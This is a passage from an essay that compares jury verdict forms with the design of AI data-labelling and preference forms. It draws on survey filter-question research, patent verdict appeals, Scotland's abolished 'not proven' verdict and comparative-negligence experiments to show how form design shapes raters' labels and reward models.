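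That kind of sympathy makes split trials a poor guide to verdict forms. Jurors in a split trial decide the first issue without hearing the later evidence, whereas the jurors in the Musk and maid cases had heard all the evidence on liability before they saw the form. The closest equivalent to a split trial in labelling would be a rater who rejects an answer after seeing only its opening.

### How people learn which answer is shorter

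Survey designers call threshold questions "filter questions". Suppose an interviewer asks whether you bought a coat in the past month. If you say yes, the interviewer asks what it cost, where you bought it and who it was for. Then the interviewer asks about shoes. By the time you reach shirts, you know that a "yes" leads to more questions.

Interviewers can keep people from learning this by asking about coats, shoes and shirts before asking for details about any of them. This is the "grouped" format, and the version with immediate follow-ups is "interleafed". In earlier experiments with questions about mental health, people said yes less often in the interleafed format, but they might have been trying to avoid a painful subject. Frauke Kreuter, Susan McCulloch and colleagues tested mainly harmless topics in *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (2011).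 People still said yes more often when the questions were grouped, so avoiding painful subjects can't be the whole explanation.

The extra yeses in the grouped format could be false, since some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer asks, and a run of quick questions could encourage them. To check this, Stephanie Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues compared answers from a telephone survey with administrative records in *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* (2014). They found that people in the interleafed format were leaving out things that had happened, and they found no sign that the grouped format produced false yeses. But the underreporting didn't occur every time, so a designer can't assume a fixed rate and correct for it.

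This research probably applies better to raters than to jurors. Musk's jurors filled in one verdict form and had no chance to learn from earlier ones. A rater who judges two hundred answers in a day quickly learns which button brings up more boxes, and if the company pays by the item, the rater also earns more by avoiding that button.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested something very similar in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Nearly 2,800 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections accepted more of the wrong suggestions. As in the survey case, people were more likely to give the answer that saved work, although here that answer was the opposite one, "this is fine".

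Whether a safety question produces too many warnings or too few depends on what raters must do after answering it. They have a reason to use "unsafe" freely if it ends the task, and to let doubtful answers through if it opens a menu of harm categories and a box for an explanation. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an earlier paper by Christoph Kern, Eckman and colleagues, shows that the design of a labelling form can affect the trained model. They collected labels for offensive and hateful tweets with five versions of a form, and models trained on the five sets of labels performed differently. The study did not directly test stopping early, so the size of that effect in AI labelling is still uncertain.

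### Labels that stop at the first mistake

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had raters mark each step of AI-written mathematics solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stop at the first incorrect step. The team published about 800,000 of these step labels with the paper.

Lightman and colleagues had good reasons to stop labeling each solution at its first mistake. One mistake is enough to show that a solution is flawed, so labeling the remaining steps would have cost money without changing that conclusion. Stopping there also simplified their comparison of step labels with final-answer labels, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake.

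The method also suits the kind of solution it was designed for. Once a proof divides by zero, it is unclear what "correct" would mean for the next line. A rater could judge whether the line follows from the one before or whether it is true, and the two judgments may differ.

The missing labels matter more with newer models, which often correct their own mistakes. Suppose a model writes in its third step that 7 × 8 is 54, uses 54 in its fourth, corrects the product to 56 in its fifth, and gets the right answer in its sixth. A rater who stops at the third step never records the correction. If the developer treats every step after the first mistake as wrong, training will penalise the model for correcting itself.

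*Beyond the First Error* (2025), by Zhaohui Yang and colleagues, makes this criticism of earlier training data. Its method also labels later steps, distinguishing those that carry an error forward from those that end it. An AI model labelled the 1.7 million samples, which removes much of the cost that made stopping attractive. Stopping at the first error remains common in testing. *ProcessBench* (2024), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, has 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest mistake, and it scores a model on whether it finds the same mistake. This is a sensible test of error detection, but a model could do well on it and still be bad at recognising when a solution recovers from a mistake.

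Each step is also a fresh chance to stop by accident. If a rater wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a flawless ten-step solution survives is:

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

Raters would therefore mark a false "first mistake" in about 26% of flawless ten-step solutions and about 60% of flawless thirty-step solutions, and every step after the marked one would go unlabeled. A rater who had to continue to the end might notice that the later steps worked out and reconsider.

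### Safety first, and then no quality rating

Developers often want a rater to judge both whether an answer is safe and how good it is. Putting the safety question first seems natural, as with the time limit in Musk's case. If an answer could get someone hurt, it may not matter how well it is written.

Early chatbot research used the same structure with a different threshold. Google's *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), by Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues, asked raters whether a reply made sense and, only if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. Stopping after a nonsensical reply loses little, because it is hard to say whether gibberish is specific. Stopping after an unsafe answer can lose more, since the answer may still be clear, accurate and responsive.

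When Meta collected safety data for its Llama 2 models in 2023, raters recorded which of two responses were safe and chose the better one even if one or both were unsafe. Hugo Touvron and colleagues reported in *Llama 2* that both responses were unsafe in 35% of the safety data, and only the preferred one was safe in another 18%. A form that ended after any unsafe response would have lost the preference in more than half of the comparisons. Some of those preferences are useful, since a developer may want to know which of two unsafe responses is less bad.

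Ending the task early can affect the quality ratings. Suppose raters check 1,000 answers, 100 of which are unsafe, and flagging an answer as unsafe ends the task. The raters flag 80 of the unsafe answers and mistakenly flag 45 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged, so no quality rating | Passed, then rated for quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

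These raters are fairly good, catching 80% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagging only 5% of the safe ones. Yet 45 of their 125 flags, or 36%, are mistakes, because there were far more safe answers than unsafe ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers had been unsafe, the same raters would have flagged eight of them and about 50 safe ones, so about 86% of the flags would have been mistakes.

The incentives described in the survey research would change these figures. If flagging is the quickest way to finish an item and raters begin to flag 10% of the safe answers, then 90 of 170 flags are wrong, or 53%. If flagging instead requires extra paperwork, raters might flag only 60 unsafe answers and 20 safe ones. The share of mistaken flags would then fall to 25%, even though 40 unsafe answers would pass instead of 20.

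None of the 125 flagged answers has a quality rating. These losses are unlikely to be random. If they were, losing an eighth of the ratings wouldn't matter much. A good answer to the patient on warfarin mentions serious bleeding, and a hurried rater may flag it for sounding alarming. Suppose 90 of the 900 safe answers are about medicines, and 30 of the 45 mistaken flags are on those answers. Then a third of the safe answers about medicines would have no quality rating, compared with less than 2% of the other safe answers.

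Now suppose that raters tend to flag frank and detailed answers, so 24 of those 30 wrongly flagged answers are good, compared with 30 of the other 60. The true share of good answers among the safe medical ones is 54 out of 90, or 60%. The company has ratings for only the other 60, so it calculates 50%. If its software fills in every missing rating as "bad", the figure drops to 33%. A reward model trained on those filled-in ratings would learn to give low scores to the answers that warned patients most clearly.

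## What does a yes-or-no answer hide?

A yes or no leaves out the reasons for the answer and how sure the person was. A rater who can barely tell two answers apart leaves the same record as a rater who finds one of them dangerous. In 2025 an American appeals court set aside a $300 million award because the reasons behind the verdict were missing. Doubt is harder to record than reasons, because adding an option such as "unsure", or Scotland's old verdict of "not proven", changes what people decide as well as what they can express.

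### One question about five patents

In 2019 Optis Cellular Technology and related companies accused Apple of infringing five patents on 4G wireless technology. A patent ends with numbered "claims", each describing something the owner can stop others from making or selling, and a product that infringes any one claim infringes the patent. Both sides wanted the jury to answer a separate question about each patent. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Optis Cellular Tech., LLC v. Apple Inc* (2025), the trial court instead asked a single question about all five patents, which was whether Apple had infringed "ANY of the Asserted Claims".

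The jury answered yes in August 2020 and awarded $506.2 million. Rodney Gilstrap, the trial judge, ordered a new trial on the amount alone because the jurors had not heard evidence about Optis's duty to license its patents on fair terms. A second jury awarded $300 million in 2021. RPX explains in *Judge Gilstrap's Use of General Verdict Form Undercuts $300M PanOptis Award* (2025) that this award rested on the first jury's finding, so the second jury had to set damages for infringement that the first had never specified.

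Bloomberg Government's *Jury Unanimity Targeted in Patent Appeals Totaling $530 Million* (2025) reports an example Judge Leonard Stark gave during the appeal, in which all the jurors think there was infringement but split five ways over which patent. With five jurors, one favoring each patent, the patent owner would lose four to one on every patent, yet the jury would have to answer yes. Stark said that nothing in the record, including the size of the award, made him "even reasonably certain" that this hadn't happened. The opposite happened in Iuliano's contract example, where every element passed although nearly every juror rejected the claim.

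The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in patent cases, vacated the verdict on 16 June 2025. It reasoned that each patent is a separate legal claim, and that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees jury trials in federal civil cases, entitles a defendant to a unanimous decision on each one. Patently-O's *Federal Circuit Vacates $300 Million Jury Verdict on Multiple Grounds* (2025) lists three other errors in the case, but the verdict form alone required a new trial on infringement.

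A year later, on 4 June 2026, the Federal Circuit applied the same rule and vacated a much smaller award. Ollnova Technologies had accused ecobee, which makes smart thermostats, of infringing four patents on wireless building controls. The two companies jointly proposed a question for each patent, but Gilstrap again asked one question about all of them, and the jury awarded $11.5 million.

Ollnova had argued that the judge's instructions solved the problem, because they told jurors to be unanimous and to consider infringement claim by claim. Drawing on the Apple case, the court replied that jurors could follow those instructions and still believe they had to agree only on the question in front of them (Chen, 2026, *Ollnova Technologies Ltd. v. ecobee Technologies ULC*). Labelling guidelines can have the same problem. Raters may read ten pages about kinds of harm and then see a form on which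 they only have to agree that something is wrong.

The jury in Ollnova's case decided separately that the asserted claims of one of the four patents were invalid. But the Eastern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2024) lists all thirteen disputed claims, including the invalid ones, and records that ecobee infringed "one or more" of them. Some jurors may have had only the invalid patent in mind when they answered yes. The award suggests they thought a valid patent was infringed too, since nobody owes damages for infringing an invalid one, but the form doesn't show which one.

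A jury awarded USAA, a financial company, $218.5 million from PNC Bank over four patents. A tribunal at the US Patent Office later struck down one of them. PNC argued that the jury's single yes might have rested on that patent alone, the kind of doubt WilmerHale warned about with general verdicts.

The Apple case went to a third jury, which found on 12 February 2026 that Apple had infringed none of the five patents, as Bloomberg Government's *Apple Beats Optis Wireless Patent Claims in New Verdict (2)* (2026) reports. This verdict does not prove that the combined question produced a false yes in 2020, because different jurors heard a different trial more than five years later, and either jury could have been mistaken. ip fray's *Optis asks Judge Gilstrap for re-re-retrial against Apple* (2026) reports that Optis has asked the judge to overrule the third jury and hold a fourth trial.

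### Why would a judge keep the form short?

Gilstrap presides over more patent trials than any other American judge, so he has seen many confused jurors. Dennis Abdelnour, a patent litigator quoted by Bloomberg Government, thought the judge was experimenting out of concern for jurors and wanted to help them reach a verdict more easily. Judges also generally worry that detailed forms produce contradictory findings, according to Patently-O.

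Those concerns are reasonable, but they don't fit these forms very well. In the ecobee case, Gilstrap's form asked about invalidity claim by claim, so the jurors already had to separate the patents. Asking about infringement patent by patent would have added three questions and could have produced contradictions. But the single question only kept any disagreement between jurors off the form, without removing it.

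A better argument for the short form is that it saves trial time. Law360's *Fed. Circ. Won't Trade Detailed Verdicts For Efficiency* reports that, according to lawyers, the ecobee decision makes it harder to present information about individual patents without a longer trial. If jurors heard too little about a patent to judge it separately, neither a separate question nor a combined one will supply the missing evidence, but the combined question makes the gap harder to notice.

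Patent owners usually prefer the combined question and defendants resist it, because the owner needs only one yes. Cleary Gottlieb now advises owners to ask for separate questions anyway, since an appeals court could overturn a win on the combined question five years later.

The court required at least one question for each patent, but allowed for cases in which the infringement issue is identical across several patents. It left open whether jurors must also agree on the claim. Criminal courts have also had to decide what jurors must agree on. In Schad v. Arizona (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction even though some jurors may have believed that the killing was premeditated and others that it happened during a robbery. In Richardson v. United States (1999), it held that jurors deciding whether someone ran a continuing drug enterprise must agree on which specific crimes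 made up the series. Roughly, jurors must agree on each separate wrong but may disagree about how the defendant committed it, and judges often find it hard to tell the two apart.

### Three raters with three reasons

Suppose a user asks an AI model to write an angry letter to a neighbour. The draft mentions which school the neighbour's children attend, accuses him of stealing a bicycle, and says he will regret it. Three raters mark the draft as harmful. One worries about the children's privacy, another objects to the unproven accusation, and the third reads the last line as a threat. The dataset records only that all three voted "harmful".

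If the company then asked about each fault separately, it might learn that all three raters object to all three faults and had each acted on the first one they noticed, which would make the letter a very clear case of harm. But if each rater thought the other two complaints were silly, every complaint would lose by two votes to one, as in Stark's example, and the letter would be a borderline case that happened to annoy three people in different ways.

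Unlike a court, the company may not care which it is. If it only has to decide whether to send this letter, three objections on different grounds are a good reason not to. The grounds matter when the company uses the label for something else, such as training a privacy filter, deciding which guideline to rewrite, or telling the public how often its model makes threats.

Unexplained agreement can also arise by accident. Suppose raters look for ten kinds of harm in a harmless output and wrongly see each kind 5% of the time, with independent mistakes. Each rater then has about a 40% chance of finding at least one:

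1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

All three raters will flag the output about 6.4% of the time (0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40), but they will all flag it for the same kind of harm only about 0.1% of the time. A form that records only "harmful" would therefore produce about fifty times as many false unanimous flags as one that required agreement on a reason. Real raters make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the difference. Still, asking a single yes-or-no question about a long list of prohibited harms is likely to make raters appear to agree when they have flagged different harms.

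Even raters who choose the same category can have different reasons. If two raters both choose "privacy", one could be thinking of the school and the other of the neighbour's surname. A company can't keep dividing reasons forever, so it might reasonably stop when a finer distinction would no longer change what it does. The extra detail may or may not also train a better model.

### Narrow majorities and clear ones

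Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, A and B, and prefer A by 51 to 49. On another pair, they prefer A by 95 to 5. A company that stores only the majority's choice records "A is better" both times.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much information this loses. If a reward model learns from all the individual votes, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the votes for A divided by the votes for B, which is about 0.04 for the close pair and 2.94 for the clear one. If the model learns only from majority labels, both pairs look as if everyone chose A. The formula gives A a 100% chance of being chosen only when the difference is infinite, so training keeps pushing both pairs of scores apart until some other limit stops it.

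Companies rarely pay 100 people to compare the same two answers. When only one person rates each pair, there is no split to record. A reward model can still learn something about close calls from many similar pairs if different raters judged them differently. The company can also ask raters how strong their preference is, or allow ties.

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry formula to allow ties. Their version subtracts a constant, c, from the difference between the scores:

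P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB − c)))

The chance that a rater prefers B has the same form with the scores swapped, and whatever probability remains is the chance of a tie. If c is zero, ties never happen. With c set at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Difference between the scores | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 1 | 62% | 20% | 18% |
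| 3 | 92% | 5% | 3% |

A tie therefore tells the reward model that the scores are probably close, which a forced choice between equal answers can't do.

The same subtraction can represent how strongly a rater prefers one answer. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had raters say whether the answer they preferred was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Raters who were unsure also used the last grade. In training, the researchers subtracted a larger number for a stronger preference and nothing for a negligible one. The reward model then had to give clearly different answers scores that were further apart to fit the labels equally well. This helped mainly on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

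Their results also show that some labels contain little information. On Meta's own helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with raters about 81% of the time when the raters had called one answer significantly better, but only about 55% of the time when they had called the difference negligible. Guessing would get 50%. The strength ratings had therefore identified in advance which labels the model would match little better than chance.

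In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Zhilin Wang and colleagues instead gave stronger preferences more weight in training, much as if the reward model had seen those pairs several times. In their comparison, this worked better than subtracting a margin or ignoring strength. So asking raters how strong their preferences are can help, but the benefit depends on how the developer uses the answers. Raters also have to use the scale in similar ways. If one person calls every preference "significant" and another never does, the weights will partly reflect the raters' temperaments.

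### Ties, and pairs in which both answers are bad

A rater may say "tie" because both answers are excellent or because both are terrible. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, gave users separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Its usual ranking method counted either choice as half a win for each model. If a user asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, two answers that warned of the bleeding risk would have the same effect on the ranking as two that left it out.

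Raphael Tang, Crystina Zhang and colleagues questioned this method in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025). They suspected that draws had more to do with the question than with the models, since any two competent models will tie when asked for the capital of France. When they stopped updating the models' ratings after draws in three sets of arena data, predictions of later results, including draws, became 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms under all four rating methods they tried. Draws were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions as on others.

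The improvement is small, but it shows that a developer can collect an extra answer and then misread it. A tie on a very easy question is weak evidence that two models are equally good, but it is still decent evidence that their two answers are equally good, which is what a reward model has to learn.

Ties can harm training if the method doesn't allow for them. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Jinghong Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. When they added tied pairs to the training data for the ordinary method, treating one answer in each pair as the winner, translation and summarization got worse. Versions of the method that allow ties, including one based on Rao and Kupper's formula, let them add the same pairs without that loss.

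Developers have also started to test how reward models score ties. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Saumya Malik and colleagues, includes questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one and give red and green similar scores. If raters were forced to choose between red and green, their choices would reflect only their taste in colours.

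### Scotland's third verdict

For about three centuries, Scottish juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two had the same legal effect: the accused went free. *Proven and not proven* (Curley, Munro and colleagues, 2022) traces the third verdict to the special verdicts of the late seventeenth century. After juries had refused to convict people under oppressive laws, Scottish courts allowed them to say only whether each factual allegation was proven, and the judge then decided guilt. Juries recovered the general verdict in the early eighteenth century, but "not proven" stayed.

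Supporters of the "not proven" verdict thought it made acquittals more informative. A juror can vote "not guilty" because the accused seems innocent or because the evidence falls just short, and only the three-verdict system let a jury distinguish the two. Opponents thought the verdict was unfair to people whom the law presumes innocent, because someone acquitted with "not proven" might live under suspicion without any chance to answer it. An AI output has no reputation to protect, so this objection doesn't apply to labelling.

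Experiments suggest that the extra verdict, "not proven", draws people away from "guilty" as well as "not guilty", so it does more than divide acquittals into two kinds. In a 2021 study that Curley and colleagues describe, making it available reduced guilty verdicts by 38% and not guilty verdicts by 74%.

The largest Scottish experiment, which Ormston describes in *Getting inside the jury room*, had 863 mock jurors in 64 juries. They watched an hour-long film of either a rape trial or an assault trial and deliberated for up to 90 minutes. The researchers varied the size of the jury, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether it could return "not proven". In the assault trial, jurors were more likely to favour conviction when they had only two verdicts to choose from. In the rape trial, the difference was too small to separate from chance, which matters because much of the public argument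 was about rape cases. The jurors also had inconsistent ideas about what "not proven" meant.

Hope and colleagues, who tested the third verdict with mock jurors in 2008, offered compromise as one possible explanation for such results. An undecided juror can choose the middle verdict, and a divided jury can settle on it. But a later experiment suggests that compromise isn't the whole explanation. Curley and colleagues showed 227 people a filmed murder trial and gave them one of three lists: "guilty" and "not guilty", "proven" and "not proven", or all three Scottish verdicts. People given "guilty" and "not guilty" convicted more often than either of the other groups. "Proven" and "not proven" include no middle option, so the wording probably mattered too. Perhaps "proven" made people think harder about the standard of proof, or perhaps they wanted to call a murderer "guilty". These jurors decided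 alone, so the experiment can't show whether deliberation would change the result.

The Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025 abolished the "not proven" verdict for trials starting on or after 1 January 2026. It also raised the majority needed to convict from eight of fifteen jurors to two thirds. Abolishing the verdict may produce more convictions, while the higher threshold should produce fewer, so simply comparing conviction rates before and after won't isolate the effect of either change.

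### Lesser charges and the attraction of the middle

Criminal juries elsewhere often have another kind of middle option; in a murder trial, for example, the judge may let them convict of manslaughter instead. Neil Vidmar tested the effect of removing such options in *Effects of Decision Alternatives on the Verdicts and Social Perceptions of Simulated Jurors* (1972). When people could choose only between first-degree murder and acquittal, 13 of 24 acquitted. When second-degree murder and manslaughter were also options, only 2 of 24 did.

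Many of the 13 probably thought the defendant was guilty of something less than first-degree murder but had no way to say so. American courts worry about the opposite mistake. In Keeble v. United States (1973), the Supreme Court reasoned that jurors who are sure the defendant did something serious may convict him of too grave a crime rather than let him go. It relied on that reasoning in Beck v. Alabama (1980), when it struck down a law that made juries in death penalty cases choose between the capital charge and acquittal. Both mistakes happen because none of the options matches what jurors believe, so they have to pick a wrong one, and their feelings about the defendant may decide which.

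One drawback of adding options is that a new one can change which of the existing ones people prefer. In *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (1996), Mark Kelman, Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky gave people a homicide case with different lists of possible convictions. More people chose a given charge when it was between a harsher and a milder one than when it was at the end of the list. The facts were the same, so the extra charge can't have helped these people express an opinion they already held. Prosecutors could therefore add a very severe charge to make the next one down look moderate.

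A scale for rating preferences probably has the same weakness. If a company adds "vastly better" above "much better", some raters may start using "much better" for differences they used to call slight. The company could mistake this shift for an improvement in its model. It is safer to compare strength ratings only when raters used the same scale, and to show some old pairs to new raters after any change to the scale.

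### The case for making people choose

A drawback of middle options is that people use them to avoid work. Jon Krosnick and colleagues compared survey questions with and without a "no opinion" option in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). People chose that option more often late in the survey, when they could answer privately, and when they put in little effort. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent, so many people who would have chosen "no opinion" evidently had an opinion. A tired rater near the end of a shift will find an "unsure" button just as attractive.

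People can also know more than they think they do. In the 1880s, Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people judge which of two nearly equal pressures on a finger was greater, and made them answer even when they felt no difference. These apparent guesses were right about three times in five. Raters this uncertain might all press an "unsure" button if they had one, and their answers would reveal nothing about which option is right. But if 101 raters have to choose, and each has a 60% chance of being right and makes independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 98% of the time.

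Peirce and Jastrow also recorded how confident people felt. Without that record, nobody could have told the guesses from the firm judgments. In the same situation, a company that forces a choice and collects one label for each pair would store the wrong label 40% of the time and treat it like any other.

Courts can force a choice more safely because the burden of proof settles ties. A rater who must choose between two AI answers but sees no difference has no such rule, and might pick the longer answer or the one on the left. If many raters break ties the same way, pooling their labels will strengthen the bias instead of cancelling it.

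AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of human raters, have the same habits. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 of them on pairs in which the worse answer looked better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even when averaged over both orders of the answers. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity matched the labels 85% of the time, and 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

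The models therefore contained useful information about which answer was better that their verdicts left out. This result comes from pairs of answers designed to fool the models. The advantage of using the extra information almost disappeared on some ordinary preference data, and it disappeared completely in two tasks where a model scored one answer at a time against a rubric. A company can't go back and read what a human rater's verdict left out, so it has to ask the rater at the time.

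Forced choices can also mislead a company about which AI judge to use. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Luke Guerdan and colleagues studied rating tasks with more than one reasonable answer. For example, a comment might count as toxic on one fair reading of the guidelines but not on another. People and AI models can choose differently when they must pick one label, even if they agree on which labels are reasonable. Across 11 tasks, choosing an AI judge by its agreement with forced human labels sometimes produced a judge about 30% worse than the one chosen by letting people mark every reasonable answer.

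The value of a forced choice depends on why the rater hesitates. If two answers differ slightly in clarity, even a hesitant preference is useful, especially when collected from many raters. But more raters won't help if none of them knows how ibuprofen and warfarin interact. They need a way to say "I don't know enough to judge this", so that the company can send the answer to an expert. With a button marked only "unsure", the company couldn't tell this case from one where a rater found two jokes equally funny.

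## Do people answer the question asked or the outcome they want?

Jurors and raters may choose an answer for the outcome it will produce, even when they have every option they need. A juror who wants an injured driver to get some money can put the driver's share of the blame at 50% when 60% seems closer to the truth. Records of real trials suggest that some American juries do this. People can also slant their answers unintentionally, because once they favour one side, they start to see the evidence on every other question as more favourable to that side.

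### Should jurors know what their answers will do?

This dispute is sharpest in comparative negligence cases, where the injured person was partly to blame and the jury divides the blame in percentages. A driver who lost $100,000 and was 40% at fault gets $60,000. Some American states reduce the award this way at any percentage. Most add a cutoff, usually just above 50%, so a driver who is 50% at fault gets $50,000 and one who is 51% at fault gets nothing.

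Lawyers call keeping the cutoff from the jury "blindfolding." Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998), in *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, call the opposite policy a "sunshine" rule and trace blindfolding to Wisconsin, which has long preferred special verdicts. In 1890 the state's supreme court ruled that jurors must not consider how their answers would affect the parties, and in 1907 it held that a judge telling them was grounds for overturning the verdict. Supporters of blindfolding fear that jurors who know the cutoff will pick a winner first and then choose a percentage to match.

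Opponents reply that jurors guess at the consequences anyway, and may guess wrong. Under Wisconsin's original cutoff, a plaintiff who was exactly 50% at fault got nothing. Uninformed juries in states with that rule often split the blame evenly, a natural choice when they can't measure it to the nearest point. Many of them presumably thought they were giving the plaintiff half the damages. Wisconsin eventually changed its cutoff so that an even split did award half, but it still kept jurors uninformed about the effect of their answers.

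Colorado's courts disagreed on the same issue in the 1970s. An appeals court thought jurors would try to anticipate the result, so they should understand it correctly. The state's supreme court answered that jurors didn't need to consider how much the plaintiff received. The legislature then sided with the appeals court, and most states with a cutoff now let juries know about it.

The two sides also disagree about what a percentage of blame is. If it is a fact, like the speed of a truck, a juror who adjusts it to help someone misreports it. Opponents of blindfolding think it is closer to a moral judgment, and that nobody can sensibly say how much blame a person deserves without knowing how it will affect them.

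### Dawn McKey's share of the blame

Leibman and colleagues tested the two rules on 489 students from seven American campuses. The students watched a four-hour video based on a real Indiana case. A pizza company's truck had hit sixteen-year-old Dawn McKey's car after she pulled out from a side road, leaving her with severe brain damage. Juries of six or seven divided the blame between Dawn, the company and the State of Indiana, which was responsible for the dangerous junction. The judge and Dawn's lawyer told 45 juries that she would get nothing if she was more than 50% at fault. The other 39 juries heard nothing about a cutoff.

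| | Uninformed juries | Informed juries |
|---|---|---|
| Average blame on the company | 16.3% | 29.3% |
| Average blame on the state | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Average blame on both together | 34.4% | 44.0% |
| Juries whose findings entitled Dawn to money | 31% | 40% |
| Average award when she won | $3.16 million | $2.61 million |
| Average award over all juries | $0.97 million | $1.03 million |

Informed juries put almost ten points less blame on Dawn, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how often she won could easily be due to chance, because she won only 12 times in one group and 17 in the other. About 38% of the informed jurors agreed that knowing the cutoff had led them to put more blame on the defendants. Still, most informed juries left Dawn with nothing despite her serious injuries, so there were limits to how far they would go to help her.

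The juries that refused her money are the most puzzling. Among them, informed juries assigned her 65.9% of the blame on average, compared with 78.5% for uninformed juries. If informed juries had only been lowering her share when it was just above the cutoff, the juries that still refused her money would have been those that blamed her most, and their average would have been higher than that of the uninformed juries. Some informed juries therefore seem to have judged her less harshly even when it gained her nothing. Sympathy could have softened their view of the evidence, or they could have stayed closer to 50% because the judge and the lawyer had mentioned that number.

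The uninformed juries filled in awards for Dawn that averaged $1.41 million. The cutoff would have reduced the average to $0.97 million, so Dawn would not have received nearly a third of the money they thought they were giving her.

### The missing plaintiffs above 50%

In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) looked for the same behaviour in 823 real jury findings from 2001 and 2005. They compared states that have a cutoff above 50% with states that have none. Nearly all the juries in the first group probably knew about the cutoff.

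The last column of this table is a check on their argument. Plaintiffs who expect to get most of the blame have little reason to sue in a state with a cutoff, so fewer of their cases reach a jury. If nothing else differed, every other share would rise in proportion.

| Plaintiff's share of the blame | States without a cutoff | States with a cutoff | Expected with a cutoff if high-blame cases had merely dropped out |
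|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 18.9% |
| Above 50% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Missing lawsuits could account for the whole drop from 21.9% to 7.6%, but not for how juries divided the blame in the remaining cases. Juries assigned 40–49% of the blame to about five more plaintiffs in every hundred than expected, and a jury that wanted a plaintiff to receive damages would choose that range. The raw figures therefore support Best and Donohue's conclusion that juries adjust the blame, though by less than the drop suggests. After controlling for case type, the parties and state population, Best and Donohue estimated larger shifts of 12 points for the 40–49% range and 13 points for exactly 50%.

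Wisconsin juries are officially not told about the 50% cutoff, yet only one of the 28 in the sample assigned a plaintiff more than 50% of the fault. Best and Donohue suspect that the jurors knew about the cutoff anyway. Alternatively, plaintiffs with weak cases may have stayed out of court. The sample is too small to tell which explanation is right.

Jurors can adjust the money as well as the blame. They are supposed to report the plaintiff's full losses, and the court reduces the sum afterwards for her share of the fault. Best and Donohue cite a 1985 study by James Hammitt and colleagues which found that partly negligent plaintiffs got smaller awards even before that reduction. Suppose the jurors think the driver who lost $100,000 and was 40% at fault was careless, so they put her losses at only $80,000. The court then takes off 40%, and she gets $48,000 instead of $60,000 because her award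 was reduced twice for the same fault. Psychologists call this double discounting and have reproduced it with mock jurors in a medical malpractice case.

Some of this may come from poor instructions. A juror in a North Carolina malpractice case complained of being "thrown in a box and had to come out with a number". Greene and Bornstein (2000) argue in *Precious Little Guidance* that jurors given such vague directions are likely to let the evidence about fault influence the damages. A specific warning seems to help. *The Impact of Jury Instructions on the Fusion of Liability* reports a mock-jury experiment in which the defendant's conduct affected awards less when the judge told jurors not to lower them because of doubts about fault or raise them as a punishment. Splitting the trial into two parts did not reduce the effect of the defendant's conduct.

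### How a favoured conclusion changes the facts

To slant an answer on purpose, a juror has to know or guess what effect it will have. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) describes a process that requires no such intent, called coherence-based reasoning. Simon argues that people not only draw conclusions from the facts but also revise their view of the facts as a conclusion starts to look attractive, until nearly everything supports it.

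The main evidence comes from experiments that Holyoak and Simon published in 1999. Students judged a libel case in which a company sued an investor who had predicted its failure on an online bulletin board. The case depended on several separate disputes, such as whether the message had caused the company's collapse, and whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. The students' opinions on these points were largely unrelated before they read the case, but by the time they gave a verdict, most of their opinions favoured the side they had chosen.

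One answer can reasonably affect another, as with malice and defamation in the maid's case. But whether a bulletin board resembles a newspaper is no evidence about why a company failed, so there was no logical reason for those two opinions to change together.

Simon (2004) reviews earlier findings that people's opinions shifted both before and after they committed to a decision, but mostly before. People therefore don't seem to be only justifying a choice they have already made. A form that hides the verdict question until the end, or leaves it out, wouldn't prevent the shift, because jurors can lean towards one side while they are still answering question 1.

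This is a likely reason the maid's jurors answered all four questions in her favour about twice as often as they would have if their answers had been independent. The questions were partly connected, but some jurors may also have taken her side and seen each element accordingly. Wiggins and Breckler suspected something similar in their own experiment.

### Dr Spock and the ten questions

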